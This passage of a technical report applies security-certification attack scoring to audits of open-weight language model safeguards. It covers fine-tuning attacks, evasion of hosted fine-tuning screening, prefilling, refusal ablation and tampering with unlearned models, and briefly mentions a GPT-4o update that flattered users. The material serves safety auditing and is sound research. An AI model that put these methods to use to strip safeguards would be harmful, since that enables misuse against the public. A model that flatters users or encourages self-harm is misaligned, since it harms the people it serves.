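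The manual's example is a terminal protected by a code of at least four digits, all different and not in sequence. There are 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 = 5,040 four-digit codes without repeats, and removing the 14 sequences leaves 5,026. An attacker finds the right one after 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour and needs about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment can do this, and the manual gives the attack 1 point. However, it also calls the attacker's access "easy", which adds a point in the table, so the total should arguably be 2. The difference has no consequence here, but it shows how much judgement goes into the scores. Common Criteria describes the values as not mathematically proven and allows certifiers to adjust them for a particular technology.

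### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives one score for the whole effort, from first idea to success. Smartcard certifiers divide it in two. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the European version of their rules, evaluators first score finding the attack ("identification"), which includes developing it and showing that it works. They then score repeating it on another card ("exploitation"), on the assumption that a different attacker does this with a step-by-step script from the first. The final score is the sum. The points for time and expertise, as given in Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the text on which the European version is based, are:

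| | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |

A month spent repeating the attack on each card earns more points than a month spent discovering it. This is reasonable, since attackers must repeat the attack on every card after discovering it once.

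Two further rules matter for models. Once certifiers decide that a type of attack is mature, the time and expertise that went into inventing it no longer earn points. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack earns no points, because the script already contains the key.

Smartcard scores have their own scale. A card gets no rating at 15 points or fewer and needs 31 to count as resistant to High attackers (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). A score therefore means little unless the evaluator says which table it came from.

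### Two attacks on an open-weight model

Certifiers have no established point table for language models. A working group of the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), has begun a project on applying attack potential to deep learning. For now, the general table can at least show how a released model would score. The scores below are illustrative, and the durations are assumed.

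In the first attack, someone familiar with fine-tuning removes a model's refusal training within a day, using a short run on one rented chip. The second attack targets a model whose developer filtered a specialist subject out of the training data. A machine-learning expert and an expert in the subject spend five weeks assembling documents and running trials, then train the model for six days on a rented cluster.

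| Factor | Short run against refusal training | Long run against filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | within a day: 0 | about six weeks: 7 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 3 (Basic) | 19 (Moderate) |

If its safeguard were refusal training, the model would fail at every level. A very large model might need a cluster even for the short run, but that would add four points and bring the total to only 7. With filtering, the model would resist Enhanced-Basic attackers and pass AVA_VAN.3 if the long run were the lowest-scoring attack that works.

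Window of opportunity is zero in both columns, and will be for any attack on released weights, because the attacker can make as many copies as needed and work on them unmonitored. Knowledge of the product is normally zero too. It could score higher if an attack depended on details the developer hadn't disclosed, such as the exact filtering rules, but an attacker who trains the model on new documents doesn't need those rules.

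These two factors can contribute up to 21 points for an ordinary product. Without them, a model's rating depends only on time, expertise and equipment, so high scores are hard to reach. An attack that takes a day can score at most 17, even if it needs experts from several fields and several kinds of bespoke equipment. With standard equipment, an attack reaches 25 points only if it would take a team of such experts more than five months, or a single expert more than six.

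The 19 points are also less certain than they look. The smartcard rules, as O'Donoghue summarises them, treat equipment that costs more than €200,000 as bespoke. If renting the cluster cost more than that, the same attack would score 22 and move up a band. There is also some doubt about how to count time when the computer runs unattended. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2025), a related set of rules for larger devices, counts a month as 180 working hours and divides unattended machine time by three. Under those rules, six days of training, or 144 hours, would count as 48 hours. Adding five 40-hour weeks of preparation gives 248 hours, or about 1.4 months, so the score for time would still be 7.

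A more serious shortcoming is that neither data nor attempts has its own factor. In the terminal example, the number of guesses affects the score only through the time they take. Likewise, the specialist documents in the second attack affect the score only through the weeks and expertise needed to collect them. Someone who already had the documents would get a much lower score for an identical training run.

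The score also has to cover a complete attack. ENISA does not count breaking a security function as a complete attack unless the attacker also reaches what the function protects. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing would not meet this requirement if the model's answers were useless. The requirement serves the same purpose as the success condition in a model audit.

### What happens after publication

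If the two experts publish their documents and training settings, a proficient person could repeat the six-day run. That attack scores 1 point for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment, so the total falls from 19 to 8. With the same weights, the model goes from passing AVA_VAN.3 to failing at every level.

In his 2009 conference slides on Common Criteria evaluation, *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda described real attackers as experts with unlimited resources, and laboratories as having limited resources and varying expertise. He considered it hardest for a laboratory to compete when attackers have free access to a product and to knowledge about it, as they do with open weights. He also objected to a rule, still in the 2022 manual, that evaluators at the two lowest test levels need not know about attacks from conference papers or university theses.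 Researchers publish many attacks on model safeguards in such papers, so an auditor who followed this rule could miss attacks that anyone can download.

His remedy was for evaluators to keep up with public knowledge and for scores to match real attacks. Certifiers have procedures for this. At the three higher levels, evaluators are expected to search conference papers and theses as well. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, asks for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed between the last search and the certifier's final report on the evaluation. Common Criteria also tells evaluators of products built from certified components to reopen an old weakness if new technology has clearly made it easier to exploit. These procedures help a developer who can still change or withhold the product, but once a model's weights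 are released, a new search can only establish that the rating no longer holds.

O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack specialists at the industry body GlobalPlatform, criticises the use of smartcard rules for software. The rules give a lot of weight to physical attacks, in which the attacker may destroy several cards before one attempt succeeds. They therefore award points for the number of samples an attack uses, which is hardly relevant to an attack over a network. In many connected devices each unit has its own key, so a stolen key compromises only that unit, but O'Donoghue calls the result "catastrophic" if someone finds an easy way to extract the keys from the other units too.

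An attack on an open-weight model scales as soon as one person posts the altered weights, because everyone else only has to download them. The smartcard rules capture part of this by scoring the work of finding an attack and the work of repeating it, then adding the two. On time and expertise alone, finding the long attack scores 5 + 7 = 12, and repeating it from the published documents scores 4 + 2 = 6. Once the altered model is online, repeating the attack scores 0, as with the master key. The sum would then be 12 + 0 = 12, which describes only the first attackers. An auditor who uses this method should therefore report the scores for finding and repeating the attack separately.

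O'Donoghue also objects that the rules hardly consider attacks with several parts. He describes an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip that chained four weaknesses. Finding each one would earn only 6 to 8 points, far below the lowest rated band. ENISA forbids adding the four scores together, because that would count the same expert and tools four times. Evaluators have to score the chain as one attack, using the total time and the highest expertise that any step needs. An attack on a model can also be a chain, for instance if the attacker first removes the model's refusals and then trains it on the missing subject.

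His group plans a catalogue of attacks and a separate rating method for software. A draft distinguishes three levels of resistance by how well the attacker knows the target and how much time they have. It also separates general skill in analysing software from experience with one developer's products. The draft lists AI agents as a "new topic" under the time an attack takes. Agents could make scores fall quickly, since one that does a month of an expert's work in a day removes points for time and perhaps for expertise.

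### A test result and a claim of resistance

A time-boxed test records whether particular people, with the access and tools they had, broke the system in, say, ten days. A rating is a broader claim about everyone in a class of attackers, including people the evaluators never met. It resembles a concrete security claim in cryptography, except that it uses points instead of running times and has no proof.

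Penetration testing and product certification also treat limits on testers differently. A penetration test's rules of engagement may exclude a technique, and the result then doesn't cover it. A Common Criteria rating counts any possible attack, whatever the method. Evaluators also score the time an attack would take, which can be longer than the time they spent. ENISA expects a laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new smartcard chip, but the rules have a separate score for attacks that take more than four months. The laboratory may use that score only if measurements, rather than intuition or a lucky success, justify the extrapolation.

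To claim that a released model resists Enhanced-Basic attackers, an auditor must show that no attack worth 13 points or fewer would succeed. With public weights, that covers attacks by an expert with a rented cluster for two weeks (12 points), a team of experts from different fields with the same cluster for one week (13), and a proficient person with standard equipment for three months (13). A ten-day test by one expert with a cluster covers only part of the first case, and only the attacks that this expert thought of. To support the claim about all Enhanced-Basic attackers, the auditor would also have to test the other combinations or argue from measurements that those attacks would fail.

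Even a well-supported rating doesn't show the reader of an audit which combination of factors produced it. The team's week and the proficient person's three months both score 13, but a developer worried about hobbyists would care more about the second, and one worried about a well-funded group would care more about the first. Common Criteria evaluators therefore record the level of each factor next to the points for every vulnerability they report.

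## Access: what the attacker can read, change and switch off

An auditor has to specify the attacker's access to an open-weight model, even though everyone has that access and Common Criteria would therefore assign it no points. Developers put the same safeguards into models they release and models they keep on their own servers, and a safeguard that withstands an automated search over thousands of prompts can fail after a single training step.

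### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the attacker can only type messages into a finished chat product. The provider controls the settings and the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. An attacker with access to a programming interface can use their own software to send queries in bulk, write those instructions and adjust how the model picks its next token. Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer upload training examples. The provider trains a private version of the model on them and serves it through the same interface, so the weights never leave its computers. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can run and change the model on their own machine. Some developers also publish training data or earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

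| Access level | Provider can filter | Provider can log | Provider can limit | Provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | messages and answers | conversations | messages per user | the account or the model |
| Programming interface | queries and answers | queries | queries per minute, spending | the account or the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | training examples, queries and answers | examples, settings and queries | number and size of training jobs | the account, the fine-tuned model or the whole service |
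| Downloaded weights | nothing | downloads at most | nothing | the official download, but no existing copy |
| Weights plus checkpoints or training data | nothing | downloads at most | nothing | the official downloads, but no existing copy |

An earlier checkpoint can make an attack unnecessary. If a developer uses unlearning to remove a subject at the end of training but has also published a checkpoint from before the unlearning, the attacker can use that checkpoint instead. The same applies to refusal training. If the developer filters the subject out of the pretraining data, every checkpoint lacks it, but an attacker could restore it by training the model on the removed documents if they have been published.

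Many authors sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define the terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access. It counts querying an earlier checkpoint as black-box access, because the evaluator only sends inputs and reads outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts checkpoints and training data under white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for a company that has the logs and instructions of a model it deploys but not the model's internals. Penetration testers, as described earlier, use the same terms for what a tester knows beforehand. "Grey-box" alone could mean any of these, so an audit report should list what the attacker is allowed to do.

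Charnock and colleagues had trusted evaluators in mind. Their black-box level includes "helpful-only" versions of a model, which the developer never trained to refuse, and they warn that a malicious evaluator could use one for help with a cyberattack. Such a version would be more useful to an attacker than most of the permissions they class as deeper.

### Hosted and local fine-tuning

Hosted fine-tuning can be enough to remove a safeguard. Stanford HAI reported in a policy brief that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the guardrails in both models it tested. This cost $0.20 on OpenAI's hosted service.

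A provider can look for such attacks at several points. Microsoft automatically screens the uploaded examples and stops the job if they contain harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

Attackers can get around simple screening with training examples that each look harmless. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight attacks of this type and tested whether an AI agent could tell them apart from five legitimate fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data and question the model from before and after training. With its best set of tools, it caught 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, which is a single false alarm because there were only 100 audits of legitimate jobs. At the same rate, an agent that could only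 question the two models caught 1.4% of the attacks, while one that could only read the training data caught 23.1%. The training data is therefore the host's most useful evidence, and an attacker with a local copy of the model never has to show it to anyone.

Bans also make imperfect detection more useful. Suppose an attacker submits three jobs and the host has an independent 43.8% chance of missing each one. If the attacker can keep submitting jobs after a detection, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.562³, or about 82%. If the host bans the account at the first detection, the chance falls to 43.8%, unless the attacker can open another account.

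The provider can also close the service. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. They can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. An auditor of a hosted model may therefore give the attacker fine-tuning access this year and have good reason not to next year. A provider cannot withdraw an attacker's access to weights that the attacker has already downloaded.

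### Why fine-tuning changes the threat model

It is tempting to think of fine-tuning as a stronger version of prompting, but the two attackers are solving different problems. Let H(θ, x) measure how harmful a model's answer is when its weights are θ and its input is x. An attacker who can only send queries looks for

max H(θ, x) over all inputs x,

where the developer has fixed θ. An attacker who can fine-tune looks for

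max H(θ′, x) over all inputs x and all weights θ′ in R(θ, B),

where R(θ, B) is the set of weights that the attacker can reach from θ within the budget B. The developer can test θ before releasing it, but R(θ, B) contains a vast number of models that nobody has made yet. A model may refuse every harmful request while models very close to it refuse none.

Developers have often tested only the model as released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's account of its tests on gpt-oss, criticises earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker could fine-tune it. In cryptography, extra access can also change whether a system counts as secure. Counter mode withstands chosen-plaintext attacks but fails once the adversary can request decryptions.

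An attacker using hosted fine-tuning can choose θ′ but still has to get past the provider's filters to use it. Running the weights locally removes those filters, along with rate limits and detection, so a failed attempt uses only computing time and alerts nobody. The attacker can see why an attempt failed, adjust it and try again until the budget runs out.

Releasing the weights also changes the order in which the developer and attackers act. A provider that serves a model can respond to an attack, and the attacker then has to find another. In April 2025, for example, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back. The developer of an open-weight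 model acts once, before the attackers, who can then study the finished safeguard and use any methods that researchers invent after the release.

### Sixty-five unlearned models under eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison of access levels in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge, saved eight checkpoints from each method, and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65 models.

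They then ran eleven attacks on each model. Five changed only the input. Four of these searched automatically for text that would bring the knowledge back, and the fifth used a handwritten prompt. The other six were tampering attacks. Two altered the model's activations, one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it, using LoRA on biology papers, full fine-tuning on biology papers, and LoRA on harmless Wikipedia text.

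The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best checkpoint from each method, before any attack and after the most successful attack of each kind. Guessing would score 25%. The last column gives the unattacked model's score on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
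| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
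| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

An auditor who tested only input attacks would have rated most of these methods highly. With Representation Rerouting, for example, the best input attack raised the model's score by 2 percentage points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. With Erasure of Language Memory, tampering raised the score slightly above that of the original model, before unlearning.

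Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 16 steps and with at most 128 examples. However, four of the nine fine-tuning runs in their list of settings used 400 examples and 25 to 50 steps, so some of the scores in the table may come from these longer runs. The finding doesn't depend on them, because the shortest run raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. In that run, the attacker made a single update on a batch of 64 excerpts from biology papers without hazardous content. The excerpts totaled at most about 33,000 tokens, which can hardly have taught the model the missing subject.

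Several of the other runs used text from the same collection the defenders used for unlearning. The attacker in those runs therefore has the highest access level, weights plus training data. The single-step run did not need this level of access.

TAR is the exception. During training, it simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model to withstand them, and no tampering attack got it above 36%. But the TAR model could barely write fluent text before anyone attacked it. Che and colleagues combine the two effects in an unlearning score:

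(fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio score − chance)

General ability here is a weighted average, half from MT-Bench and a quarter each from two multiple-choice tests. For TAR, the score is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or about 0.09, and for Representation Rerouting it is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96. Damage alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance, because Gradient Difference left the model writing just as poorly and fine-tuning still brought its score back to 67%. TAR's training probably made the knowledge harder to recover, but it reduced general ability more than most developers would accept. An audit should therefore check the general ability of the release candidate as well as that of the attacked model.

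The tampering attacks also took little compute. Most of the fine-tuning runs used at most 16 training updates, while the automated input searches ran the model between 630 and 25,600 times to develop an attack. These counts are only a rough comparison of compute, because the texts differed in length and a training update takes more compute than a plain run of the model. Even so, the attacker with more access needed less effort and recovered more. Longer training runs, which belong to the compute part of the budget, could only have widened the gap in recovery.

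### Using tampering tests on closed models

The developer of a closed model can tamper with it even though users can't, and the results give some evidence about how well it would withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet. For each of 65 models, Che and colleagues took the better of a LoRA attack and a full fine-tuning attack. It did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the models. They then tested an input attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65.

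If fine-tuning raises a closed model's score on a hazardous subject to 40%, for example, the developer can infer that users' prompts are unlikely to raise it much further, including prompts invented after launch. In this sense, the test is more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it.

The overstatement can be large. Representation Rerouting scored 66% after tampering but only 28% after the best input attack, so a developer who relied on the tampering result would reject a method that had held up well against every prompt in the study. Milder tampering is better for predicting how models will compare. The success rates of deleting unimportant weights, disturbing the activations and fine-tuning on harmless text all rose and fell with those of the input attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the result of the worst input attack raised the correlation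 between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

The estimate is not a guarantee. The 65 models all descend from one 8-billion-parameter model and include up to nine versions of each method, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. On the original model, which is not among the 65, the best input attack beat the best tampering attack by 75% to 71%. When Che and colleagues instead used biology questions from the UK AI Security Institute, most tampering results added little to what a model's WMDP-Bio score already predicted. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, they tested eight models trained to refuse and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

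Outside auditors often can't run these tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations typically query the model without any view of its internals. To widen this access, Charnock and colleagues propose interfaces that would let evaluators fine-tune a model and read its activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Attacks that need no training

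Two studies from 2026 show why it would be a mistake for an auditor with limited time to test only fine-tuning, even if fine-tuning usually recovers more than prompting does.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defences that developers had built to survive fine-tuning. They tested a version of TAR that protects refusals, and SEAM, which trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general ability. They used two attacks that involve no training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In refusal ablation (also called abliteration), the attacker edits the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing. The table gives the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered in each of three request sets.

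| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | ordinary refusal training | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | ordinary refusal training | 7% | 11% | 97% |
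| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM hardly slowed refusal ablation. The attack lowered the model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the attacker would still have a useful model. TAR did better, but again with a large loss of capability. Its MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the model with ordinary refusal training.

The ablation rates favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. When they used a single variant, chosen in advance on other requests, the rate against SEAM was still 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. The figures for TAR are also uncertain, since the table gives 33% for the full search on HarmBench but another experiment in the same paper gives 77%.

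The second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, covers three other models, including one with a self-destructing defence and one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. It tests prefilling combined with malicious instructions and, separately, a form of refusal ablation. It reports substantial increases in harmful answers and recommends testing at the prompt, activation and weight levels before release.

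Prefilling looks weak in the table above, partly because Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening for every request. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried more than 20 strategies in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* and found prefilling consistently effective against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic openings but not openings tailored to them.

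These defences failed because the pretrained model already had the knowledge it needed for harmful behaviour, so an attacker only had to stop it from refusing. The designers had assumed that an attacker would need to teach the model that behaviour. Protection against one kind of attack may not carry over to another, in either direction. Kuo and colleagues also trained a model to withstand refusal ablation, which cut that attack's success rate by 34 percentage points but made no difference to fine-tuning attacks.

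Attackers can also combine methods from different access levels. Against a 3-billion-parameter model protected by SEAM, prefilling alone succeeded on 20% of BeaverTails requests, refusal ablation alone on 41%, and the two together on 80%. An auditor who tested the methods only separately would have reported about half the combined success rate.

An audit must therefore include every level of access below the one it grants the attacker. This follows from the definition of R(θ, B), which contains θ itself, since an attacker with the weights can leave them unchanged and just type a question. For a released model, the auditor has to test plain requests, automated prompt searches, control over the instructions and the start of the answer, edits without training, and fine-tuning, along with combinations of these. If the developer has published checkpoints or training data, the attacker gets those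 too. The audit's result is the worst outcome from any of these attacks. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing refusal safeguards, likewise reports the greatest damage that any attack in its collection achieves. It makes sense to start with the attacks that need the fewest resources, as a real attacker probably would. If prefilling alone meets the success condition, the auditor knows that the safeguard fails without doing any training.

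## Compute: how long the attacker trains

An attacker who has the weights can keep training until the money runs out, so an auditor has to decide when to stop the test attack. Published attacks on safeguards have run for between 1 and 10,000 training steps. Researchers state the limit in steps, examples, tokens, chip time or money, and a budget that looks large in one unit can look small in another.

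### Converting between units

Most developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs), which cloud companies rent out by the hour. For ordinary fine-tuning, the units are related as follows:

- examples processed = steps × batch size
- tokens processed (D) = examples processed × average length in tokens
- compute in FLOP (C) ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters
- GPU-hours = C / (FLOP per second that each chip achieves × 3,600)
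- cost = GPU-hours × hourly rent

The factor of 6 comes from counting operations. When a model reads a token, it uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Computing the gradients takes about twice that, 4N FLOP, because they are needed for both the activations and the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) credits the formula to Kaplan and colleagues (2020). Its appendix puts the gradient calculation at only 2ND, but this must be a slip, since the total would then be 4ND rather than 6ND.

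Some training methods need a different factor. LoRA skips most of the weight gradients, so it takes closer to 4ND. Developers often discard activations to save memory and recompute them later, and O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32ND with this technique. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses 5 billion per token, the full count overstates the compute twentyfold.

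A step count is hard to interpret without the batch size and the length of the examples. O'Brien and colleagues list the largest settings in ten earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks. Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps on one example at a time. Tamirisa and colleagues ran at most 500 steps, but with batches of up to 128, so their attack could process 64,000 examples, over 20 times as many. The number of steps still matters because, with the usual training algorithms, the distance the weights move in one step depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the batch size. A long run with tiny batches can therefore change a model a lot with little compute.

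Token counts are closer to compute, but people differ in which tokens they count. *A Few Steps Further* counts only the tokens in the answers the attacker trains on, not those in the requests, and warns that this count measures exposure to the data, not total compute. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

Chip time depends on the hardware and on how efficiently a run uses it. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the chip time of five earlier attacks. One attack took 1.08 hours on an A800 chip for 195 steps of full fine-tuning, or about 20 seconds per step. Another took 0.43 hours on the closely related A100 for 2,500 steps of LoRA, or about 0.6 seconds per step. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the small share of parameters that LoRA updates, but LoRA reduces computation by only about a third. Most of the gap must come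 from batch size, text length, model size or the efficiency of the run.

Two attacks that use the same chip time can still differ in how many training steps they run. Feng and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a second program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each step of reinforcement learning uses more chip time because the model has to generate the answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 steps of reinforcement learning took 1.83 GPU-hours, the same as 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

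On a 7-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement-learning attack again cost about as much as ordinary fine-tuning but did much better. A classifier judged 79% of the attacked model's answers to StrongREJECT requests harmful, and the model still scored 89% on a mathematics test. Ordinary fine-tuning at a common learning rate raised the share of harmful answers to only 66% and cut the mathematics score to 33%. A compute budget should therefore let the attacker choose the training method.

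### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues ran an unusually long attack and described it in enough detail to express it in every unit. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with different data filtering. Their strict filter removed any document that contained at least two of 6,178 terms associated with biological threats. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, a looser version that used a classifier to check the suspicious documents removed only 5%. The most compute-intensive filtering they tried added less than 1% to the training compute.

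They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one and with two protected versions of the unfiltered model. One used circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues list as Representation Rerouting in their comparison. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. The other added latent adversarial training to circuit breaking. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the activations to bring out unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

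O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them for two passes over 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats, which Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning. The two passes took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in batches of 16 excerpts of up to 2,048 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues ran full fine-tuning twice and LoRA twice on each model. As a control, they repeated the attack with the same settings on Wikipedia text.

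They also made it harder to score well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so they removed the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% before any attack and the strictly filtered model scored 35.4%. In a second version, the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on this version, and the strictly filtered model scored 24.4%, which is no better than guessing.

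The filtered models withstood the fine-tuning better than the versions with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved on earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, by more than a factor of ten. The control used the same kind of training on Wikipedia text, without the relevant subject matter. It quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. Apparently, the filtered models had little of the knowledge to recover, while circuit breaking had left it in place, where almost any training could bring it back.

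"Withstood" here means scoring lower than the other models, not staying below a threshold set in advance. The unfiltered model scored only 18 percentage points above chance on the 868 questions, which left little room for the models to differ. The published curves average the four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. No model, filtered or not, resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with a relevant passage in the input.

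Under the formula, one run takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^19. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. If that is the time for a single run, the run used 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The next table compares the attack with the pretraining of the same model.

| Unit | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as a share of pretraining |
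|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 131,130 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| FLOP, by the formula | 1.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.055% |
| GPU-hours | 34 | 15,632 | 0.22% |
| Cost at $3 an hour | about $100 | about $47,000 | 0.22% |

The share measured in steps is more than a hundred times the share measured in tokens because a pretraining step processed 4.2 million tokens and an attack step at most 32,768. All 10,000 steps of the attack covered as much text as 73 steps of pretraining. The share measured in GPU-hours is four times the share measured in FLOP because the small fine-tuning job used its chips less efficiently than the pretraining cluster did.

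A share of pretraining compute is easy to grasp, but it depends on how long the developer trained the model. If O'Brien and colleagues had trained the same model on ten times as much text, the attack would have used 0.0055% of pretraining compute instead of 0.055%, and it would still have cost $100. The share also has to use the same formula for the attack and for pretraining. Dividing 6ND for the attack by the measured 8.32ND for pretraining would give 0.04%.

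O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many. They point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, and they expect suitable training text to be harder to get than computing time.

### Budgets in published work

Much shorter attacks are common. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tested an unlearning method called PRISM, mostly on the Harry Potter novels and BBC News articles. They tried to restore the text with 50 to 150 steps on 100, 200 or 400 samples. The table compares this budget with those of the other studies and gives each study's explanation.

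| Study | Longest attack | Training data | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 150 steps | up to 400 samples | the attacker has only a small part of the forgotten text |
| Earlier full fine-tuning attacks, as listed by Feng and colleagues | 250 steps | varies | limited steps are the accepted standard in the field |
| Earlier LoRA attacks, as listed by Feng and colleagues | 2,500 steps | varies | LoRA updates few parameters, so the total cost is similar |
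| Feng and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 100 steps, and 500 in one extended test | 4,000 requests | fewer than 100 steps defeat most built-in safeguards |
| *A Few Steps Further* | 3,375 steps | 9,000 examples, three passes | to test whether resistance lasts when the attacker trains for longer |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps | about 80,000 excerpts, two passes | more steps and examples than in any of the ten earlier studies they list |

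Most of these explanations cite other research rather than an attacker's resources. Yan and colleagues do describe an attacker's resources, but a shortage of text doesn't explain why training should stop at 150 steps. The length of the attack also depends on batch size, not just on the number of steps and samples. 150 steps cover less than half of the 400 samples with one sample per batch, but cover all of them 12 times with batches of 32.

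Redundant figures can also expose errors. Feng and colleagues report that their ordinary fine-tuning attack runs for 500 steps, with two passes over the data and a batch size of 16. This matches the 4,000 examples in the main text, but an appendix lists 15,000, which would take 1,875 steps. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the paper also reports the batch size and the number of passes.

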